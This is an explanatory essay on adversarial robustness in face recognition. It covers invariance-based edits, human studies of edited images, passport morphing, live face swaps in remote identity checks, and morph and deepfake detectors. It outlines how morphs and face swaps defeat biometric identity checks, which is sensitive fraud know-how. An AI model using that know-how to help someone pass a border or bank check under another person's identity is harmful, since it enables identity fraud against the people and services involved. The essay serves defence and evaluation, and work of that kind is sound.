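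Suppose pictures are points on a line, with Anna's photo at 0 and Ben's at 10, and each allowed set contains every point within a radius r. With r = 4, the sets run from −4 to 4 and from 6 to 14, and a recogniser that switches from "Anna" to "Ben" at 5 satisfies both guarantees. With r = 6, both sets contain the points from 4 to 6, where the recogniser would have to give both names. The sets overlap once r reaches 5, half the distance between the photos. At r = 10, Anna's set contains Ben's photo.

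The recogniser can be wrong even when the sets don't overlap. Suppose viewers see Ben from point 3 onwards. With r = 4, a recogniser that meets both guarantees and is right about both original photos must still answer "Anna" at 3.5, where viewers see Ben. The safe radius is just under 3 around Anna's photo and 7 around Ben's, so no single radius suits every photo.

Under an L∞ limit of 24/255, the sets of allowed edits to two face photos overlap only if no pixel value differs by more than 48/255 between the photos. Photos of two different people almost always differ by more than that somewhere, so with pixel limits the more likely problem is that the correct label changes within a single set. Overlap is more likely in a generator's latent space, or in a set of caricatures that extends to the average face.

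A better measure of distance would solve both problems if it put every picture of Anna closer to her photo than any picture of someone else. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the recognition task itself. Anyone who had one could store one labelled photo of each person and name the person in any new picture by finding the nearest photo.

### Digits that people read differently

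Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset for which models could withstand large pixel changes. To alter an 8, for example, their program searched the training images for other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and chose the closest match, perhaps a 3. It then made the 8 more like the 3, within a set limit. In the L0 version, which counts changed pixels, the program grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and applied only some of the clusters. These successful edits changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that limited the changes.

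Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unedited. An edit counted as a success if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label.

| Edit | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L0 | Program | 55% |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The researchers then checked how often several models agreed with the new labels on the program's successful edits. The defence Binary-ABS has a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the 0.4 limit.

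| Model | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

A model that never changed its answer would score 0% in this table, so we should expect a robust model to score low. The undefended model scored higher because the edits usually changed its answer to the same new digit that people saw, at least in the L0 test. The middle column is based on only about 21 images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that robust models are more vulnerable to these edits than undefended ones.

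The clearest case is a model that other researchers had proved correct on 87% of the test digits under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 edits at that limit, successful or not, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original digit's label stays correct after every allowed change, and people gave many of the edited digits a different label.

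Such a model can still do well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain that it can use clues that are reliable in the dataset and hard to disturb, but have little to do with what people look at. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains so after changes of 0.4. Anna's dress is a similar clue in photos from one party.

Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained against large edits still did worse than the undefended model. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method had yet improved robustness to these edits while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

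### Smaller limits and ordinary photos

Edits can change the right answer even at limits far below 0.4, a change that can turn a black pixel almost mid-grey. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found such edits at 8/255, the standard limit for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos of animals and vehicles. Their best network still classified 73.7% of 10,000 photos correctly under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 edited photos that the network had misclassified.

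The researchers judged 727 of these photos invalid because they no longer fitted their original label. A photo counted as valid if two of the four raters chose that label, or if one human chose it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid photos, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, for example because the edit had turned a horse into another animal. Assuming people would have been right about every photo that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test would be about 90%. Removing the invalid photos would raise it to 96% and the network's score to 79.5%.

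Three raters from the team itself are a weak panel, and a larger one could easily find a different share of invalid photos. But even if the share were much smaller, a network could score 100% on this benchmark only by giving some answers that people reject.

Larger photos leave more room for such edits. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, edited photos of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping each edit within an L2 distance of 30. Two photos are typically about 130 apart. An edit at that limit, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Random noise of that size doesn't affect what people see. The researchers instead computed each edit to change a neural network's answer. They then showed people the edited photo for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

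Edits computed on an adversarially trained network led people to choose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the edits targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Edits computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and blending in a photo from the new category within the same size limit had almost none either. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. The network that produced the most effective edits was trained to resist edits only up to a size of 3, so these results don't contradict its robustness. But a guarantee with a radius of 30 would include edits that change people's answers.

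Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found much weaker effects. They showed people two edited versions of the same photo, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which version of an omelette photo looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version predicted by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the edits chose it 85.3% of the time. People rarely misidentified what a single picture showed, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

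The difference between the two studies more likely comes from the networks used to compute the edits than from the size of the edits. At the resolution of Veerabadran and colleagues' photos, changes of 16 steps can add up to an L2 distance of about 28, close to Gaziv and colleagues' limit, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. Gaziv and colleagues also found almost no effect when they used ordinary networks. So as networks become more robust, the attacks that still fool them may also be more likely to fool people.

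Some researchers doubt that people and networks respond to the same features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that agreement between the two on earlier adversarial images came largely from educated guesses based on colour and similar clues, and finds that it fell to near chance under better controls. That criticism is weaker against Gaziv and colleagues' edits, which shifted people's answers to a chosen category out of nine. There is also evidence that small edits can help viewers. *L-WISE* (2024) uses them to make the correct category easier to see, although one edit added what looked like a second antelope.

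None of these experiments involved identifying a person. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255, almost exactly the pixel limit used in part of StyleAT's training, fooled people on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10 photos are only 32 pixels wide, and a face crop has far more detail. It is an open question whether an edit of that size could make Anna look like Ben to someone who knows them both.

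### Where robust networks draw the line

Outside the allowed set, a robust network's boundary between two categories can fall anywhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the boundaries of four leading robust networks fall where people's do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

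Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its own pictures, while the majority answer of other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' scores are less bad than they sound, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given answer, so the four scores had to average about 50%. Still, no network scored far above the others, although that was possible.

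Seventeen other robust networks provide a better comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. Higher robust accuracy within the usual pixel limit is therefore poor evidence that a recogniser will agree with viewers about a caricature or a replaced head.

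### A contest with people as judges

If no distance can mark the edge of a category, people could mark it instead. Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest based on this idea in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or gives no answer. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture, without having to start from an original photo or limit their edits. A model loses if it makes a single confident mistake. The first model to go 90 days without one wins half of the prize money.

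At least three paid labellers judge each submitted picture, which counts only if all of them are certain that it contains one of the two objects and not the other. The object must be complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture. It must also be real, which rules out drawings, toys and sculptures but allows photorealistic computer images. Defenders can appeal to a review board. A model must correctly answer at least 80% of a set of ordinary photos, so that it can't refuse to answer everything.

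This avoids the overlap problem in two ways. Pictures between two categories fail the unanimity test, so no model has to answer them correctly. A model may also decline to answer. If it did so between 4 and 6 on the line with Anna and Ben, it would never give a wrong name there, but its answer would no longer be constant on either set.

The contest seems never to have got past its warm-up, which used three fixed attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all of them. According to the project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers are checking that submission and "preparing to launch" the full contest. The page lists results only for the warm-up. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, that status dates from April 2020, and as of October 2024 nobody had changed the project's files since September 2020.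 The warm-up result is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had warned that a model could pass if it was tailored to the three known attacks, and gave an example of a trivial defence that stopped two of them.

### What strangers can't settle about Anna

Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because almost anyone can tell them apart in any clear picture. Strangers don't know Anna's face, so they would have to compare each picture with a reference photo. In the StyleAT user study, viewers correctly judged roughly 85% of unedited same-person pairs. If three such viewers judged independently, all three would say "same" for only about 61% of these pairs. Requiring unanimity would therefore exclude many ordinary photos of Anna, and probably most of the edited ones that an identity contest would be meant to test.

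Strangers can also agree unanimously and still be wrong. Three people could all say that a photo of Anna's twin shows Anna, or that a photo of Anna with a new head shows somebody else. The second answer is correct for perceived identity, but the picture alone can't establish who stood in front of the camera. For that, a contest would need the original file or the word of somebody who was there.

Anna's friends would make a better panel for the caricature, since they know her face and can say whether the drawing captures it. In the picture with the new head, they might recognise her by her dress, and the organisers would have to decide whether that counts. If the panel were told to judge only the face, the answer would be "not Anna", but if they could use everything in the picture, it might be "Anna". The organisers' instructions would then determine the answer that the panel was supposed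 to decide. Asking friends is also impractical for a collection of a million people, and Anna may not want anybody to study photos that she has edited to stay anonymous.

A contest about celebrities would avoid some of these difficulties, because many strangers know their faces. But the rule against depictions would still exclude caricatures, and a recogniser could remain unbroken by declining to name anyone in pictures with a replaced head. The rules also assume that a clear picture has only one correct label, which may not be true of a passport photo that blends two people's faces.

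## Passport morphs and face swaps in identity checks

An attacker can cheat an identity check by changing whose face a picture shows. Someone who wants to cross a border or open a bank account as Anna needs a match with her in particular, whereas Anna could hide from a recogniser by replacing her head with almost anyone else's. To impersonate her, an attacker can use a morph, which blends two people's faces in one photo, or a face swap, which puts one person's face over another's, often in live video.

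### One passport for two people

Suppose Clara cannot travel under her own name and Anna agrees to help her. Anna applies for a passport with a photo that blends their faces. The photo looks enough like Anna for the passport office to accept it, so she receives a genuine passport. Clara can then travel on it, because the photo also looks enough like her to get her past a border guard or an automatic gate.

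In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, their guidance for the US standards agency NIST, Ngan and Grother (2025) trace the idea to a 2014 paper, "The Magic Passport". They add that nobody knows how common morphs are. The known cases were discovered during ordinary border and immigration work.

Morphs can fool a recogniser because two faces may both match a third without matching each other. Suppose Clara is the stranger from the earlier example. Her embedding (2, −2, 1) has a similarity of 0.44 to Anna's (2, 1, 2), so they don't match at a threshold of 0.6. If the morph's embedding lies halfway between theirs, at (2, −0.5, 1.5), its similarity to each is 0.85, and both women match it.

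In general, if two embeddings of equal length have similarity s, the point halfway between them has this similarity to both:

√((1 + s)/2)

For s = 0 this is 0.71, so at a threshold of 0.6 even two people with orthogonal embeddings could both match the same photo. The embedding of a real blend is rarely exactly halfway between theirs, so these figures show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

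The morph therefore lies in the overlap between the pictures that match Anna and those that match Clara. Such an overlap forces an error if a recogniser has to pick one name. A border gate only compares the passport photo with the person standing there, so it can match the photo to both women without inconsistency.

### Face swaps in remote checks

Many banks and other services verify new customers remotely. The customer typically shows an identity document and then their face, and a recogniser compares the face with the document's photo. In a face-swap attack, software replaces the attacker's face with the document holder's before the video reaches the service.

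A live face swap can respond to an unexpected request, unlike a recorded fake. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), the software transfers the movements of the person in front of the camera to the borrowed face. If the service asks for a head turn, the attacker turns their head and the borrowed face turns too, so checking the movement alone is not enough.

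### Why preserving meaning is the wrong requirement

A robustness guarantee assumes an original image with one correct label, but a morph has two originals with different labels. Anna and Clara were both photographed, so the recorded identity does not determine which label is correct. Perceived identity depends on the viewer. Ngan and Grother point out that people who know both faces notice the resemblance to each, while people who know neither see an unknown person.

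A face swap usually has a clear perceived identity, but the attacker chooses it. If Clara swaps in Anna's face, viewers see Anna, and a recogniser that gives the same answer lets Clara in. Matching viewers' judgements was useful for recognising cartoons, but here it helps the attacker.

The service must establish whether the picture is a true record of the person presenting it. That depends on how the picture was made, but a recogniser measures only likeness. The table shows why neither the picture's origin nor its likeness is enough alone.

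| What the checker receives | Matches Anna | True record of the person presenting it | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's own live video | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Clara's own live video, with Anna's document | No | Yes | Reject |
| Clara's video with Anna's face swapped in | Yes | No | Reject |
| Anna's application photo, blended with Clara's face | Yes | No | Reject |

Robustness to edits that preserve meaning helps with the top row, for example when the light is bad, but not with the bottom two, where the recogniser outputs "match" and the attacker wants to keep that result.

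### Why accurate recognisers accept morphs

NIST measures a recogniser's vulnerability by the share of morphs that both people match. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, compared this with the share of ordinary same-person pairs that the recogniser rejects. They set every threshold for a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, and gave figures for four recognisers:

| Recogniser | Morphs that both people match | Same-person pairs rejected |
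|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, unnamed | 39% | 1.2% |
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% |
| Designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The recogniser designed to resist morphs accepted about an eighth as many morphs as the unnamed one, but it rejected more than nine times as many genuine pairs. It rejected one genuine pair in nine, which is too many for an airport gate. Cybercore-002 did better than the unnamed recogniser on both measures, so resisting morphs does not always mean rejecting more genuine pairs.

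NIST had found the same general pattern two years earlier. In Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*, Ngan says that more accurate algorithms are more vulnerable to morphs. Biometrics researcher Christoph Busch pointed to the greater tolerance of accurate systems, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*.

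This explanation makes sense. A good recogniser has learned to accept Anna after ten years of ageing or in poor light, and a morph may change her face no more than these do. The threshold probably adds to the problem, because the different-person pairs that engineers use to set it don't include morphs. If a better recogniser gives strangers lower scores, engineers can lower the threshold without increasing false accepts. Morphs tend to score between strangers and genuine pairs, so they may then pass. The figures fit this account, but they compare finished products that differ in many ways, so they don't isolate tolerance as the cause. If tolerance is the cause, a recogniser hardened with StyleAT might also accept more morphs, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

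More recent evidence is mixed. In May 2026, Ngan showed that the miss rates of five leading developers had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had improved "little if at all", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna counts how many recognisers a morph fools and with how many photos of each person. In her 2022 results, over a quarter of morphs fooled all four recognisers with every photo. Her newer work, still at an early stage, suggests that recognisers are getting better at handling morphs, although the attacks are evolving too, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

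Ngan hopes the problem may disappear if developers learn to tell twins apart. This is plausible, since a recogniser that could do so would need to use finer differences between faces, and a blend alters some of those. It would still have to ignore the fine changes that come with age.

### Software that detects morphs

The alternative is to leave the recogniser unchanged and add a separate detector. A single-photo detector looks for traces of blending in the suspect picture alone, such as odd skin texture or an unnatural edge around the iris. A two-photo detector compares the suspect picture with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at the border gate. Passport offices processing a first application often have only the suspect picture.

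Both kinds of morph detector performed poorly at first. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports that single-photo detectors generally missed over 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. One detector, from the University of Bologna, missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. Its miss rate rose sharply when the researchers printed and scanned the same morphs, as happens with photos in postal applications.

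Detectors have improved considerably since then. At the same false alarm rate, the best detector missed essentially all of one set of 323 high-quality morphs in September 2019 and 98.5% of them in September 2021. By November 2022, the best was a two-photo detector, which missed 35.7%.

NIST reported in August 2025 that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best single-photo detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs from software they were trained on, but well below 40% from unfamiliar software. The best two-photo detectors catch 72% to 90% across different kinds of software. A leading two-photo detector that Ngan gave as an example in May 2026 caught roughly 72% at the same false alarm rate.

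Ngan and Grother attribute the steadier results of two-photo detectors to their use of face recognition technology. These detectors can compare the identity in the two pictures, which is closer to testing whether the photo is a true record of the traveller. A single-photo detector depends on traces left in the image, which vary with the program that made it.

A false alarm rate of 1% is still high for a border. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million travellers carry a morphed passport. A detector that catches 72% of morphs would find 72 of them and also flag 9,999 honest travellers, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Stricter settings can make a detector miss many more morphs. When Ngan and colleagues allowed the leading two-photo detector of 2022 only 1 false alarm in 1,000, it missed every morph. NIST now ranks detectors at 3 false alarms in 1,000, according to its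 results page, *FATE MORPH*.

### How a passport office can use a detector

Ngan and Grother recommend setting the detector's threshold according to the risk and the number of staff who can review alarms. A passport office that expects few morphs might choose a high threshold so that its reviewers can handle each day's alarms. For applications made from home, a lower threshold may be better, because the office can ask anyone it flags to come in for a new photo.

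At an automatic gate, the morph detector's false alarms add to the recogniser's mistaken rejections. The guidance suggests that the operator might compensate by making the recogniser slightly less strict, though it would then accept more impostors. The operator could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photo in person.

An alarm only starts an investigation, in which a reviewer can compare the ears and look for a scar or mole that appears in only one photo. A similarity score that is too low for the same person but too high for strangers is another warning sign, though ageing, injury or surgery can also produce such a score. If the passport holds fingerprints, the reviewer can check those instead of relying on the photo.

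When someone renews a passport, the office can search its database with the new photo. A genuine photo should bring up the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph may bring up two people, or one person with lower scores. Ngan and colleagues found this promising for renewals but ineffective when neither person in the morph was in the database yet.

According to NIST, the most effective measure is to stop applicants from submitting manipulated photos. If an official takes Anna's picture at the counter, she has no chance to blend it with Clara's. The 2022 slides list Norway, Sweden and, from 2025, Germany as examples. This approach requires no change to the recogniser, which remains as vulnerable to morphs as before.

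### Tests of face swaps

Firc and colleagues tested live face swaps on an identity check they had built. Each person had to hold still for two seconds, then perform a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks with two publicly available face-swap programs.

The check accepted 2 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few errors, both rates are very uncertain. The volunteers were all from one broad ethnic group, and the researchers left out sessions that ran out of time.

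A detector of fake faces that had not been trained on output from either program scored each frame. While people held still, a random attack scored higher than a random genuine session 87.8% of the time. Averaging over all the actions raised this to 98.8%, probably because a swap is harder to render well when the face moves.

Not every action helped. The detector was worse at spotting swaps from one of the programs when people covered part of the face than when they held still (0.840 compared with 0.910 on the same measure). This may be because that program was set to keep objects in front of the face intact, but the researchers did not test it with that feature off. A test that exposed older swaps can become useless or even counterproductive as the software improves.

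Slower responses were another sign of an attack. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks, depending on the program. Part of the delay comes from generating and transmitting the fake video, so faster hardware could reduce it.

Independent figures for commercial identity checks are harder to find. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 commercial systems that check whether a live person is in front of the camera. Three of the 6 systems that ask the user to do something met the required limit on accepted attacks, but only 1 of the 12 passive systems, which ask nothing of the user, did. That passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

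Those tests covered presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to the camera. Firc and colleagues note that the standard for such attacks doesn't cover video fed directly into the system, bypassing the camera, so a system could do well in the tests and still accept a face swap. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the department is now extending its programme to deepfakes and AI-generated documents.

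Other evidence shows that commercial checks can fail but gives little idea of how often. In a test environment, a team at the biometrics company iProov used a face swap to complete a mobile identity check under a false name, according to SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025). In *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, deepfakes got past 8 of 10 providers. An age check doesn't compare the face with a document, so an identity check might be harder to pass.

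### Which rules attackers follow

Neither attack fits the usual definition of an adversarial example. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argue that this mismatch is common, because real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small or invisible. They ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where those rules would apply. They accept that researchers should also consider future threats, but want real-world cases to take priority.

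Passport fraud does not meet this test for requiring that an edit preserve identity. Anna's application photo has to look like an ordinary photo and resemble both women, but nobody at the passport office has an original to compare it with, so a limit on its distance from the original would not restrict her. The face-swap attacker only has to pass the service's identity check for the length of a call.

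The wording of laws and standards matters because a company could claim to have met a security requirement after testing only faint noise. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand, among other things, inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. It does not say that these inputs must be small changes or preserve the meaning of an original, so on a natural reading it could cover morphs and face swaps. But a supplier might reply that its recogniser made no mistake, since the morph does resemble Clara. That depends on whether the recogniser's task is to measure likeness or to establish who is there.

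The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses also excludes many of these checks, because it leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Article 15 may therefore not apply to an ordinary one-to-one identity check.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning stays closer to the research tradition. It describes the typical attack on an image classifier as a small change that leaves the original class recognisable to people. This fits faint noise, but anyone who treated it as a complete list of threats would miss morphs. NIST's guidance on passport photos avoids this problem because it starts from the fraud itself.

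### Whether detecting fakes would fill the gap

Shapira and colleagues accept programs that detect morphs and face swaps as an additional layer of defence, but give several reasons why they can't replace a recogniser that is itself robust to them.

Detectors often fail on new kinds of fakes. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors that were right 94% to 99% of the time on fakes made by familiar methods. On fakes made by other methods, their accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. The severity of this weakness varies, and the detector that Firc and colleagues used did much better on fakes from unfamiliar programs. An attacker who has access to the detector can also adjust a fake until it passes.

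Even a perfect edit detector would flag harmless edits. Many people use beauty filters, and Shapira and colleagues warn that rejecting every edited picture would burden legitimate users. A passport office can reasonably ask Anna for a new photo if she has smoothed her skin, because she applies only once every few years, but a photo service that refused to sort filtered pictures would soon lose its users. To let harmless edits through, the service would have to decide which ones leave Anna recognisable, and it can't do that just by detecting that a picture has been edited.

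Services can look for evidence outside the picture. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends that fraud teams compare identity signals from several channels and improve their detection of injected video. Comparing signals would help against a convincing swap, but it requires collecting more data about honest customers.

A fake-image detector also does not identify the person in a genuine picture. If Clara applies in Anna's name with an unedited photo of herself, the detector should pass it, and only a comparison with Anna's earlier photos can reveal that the photo shows the wrong woman.
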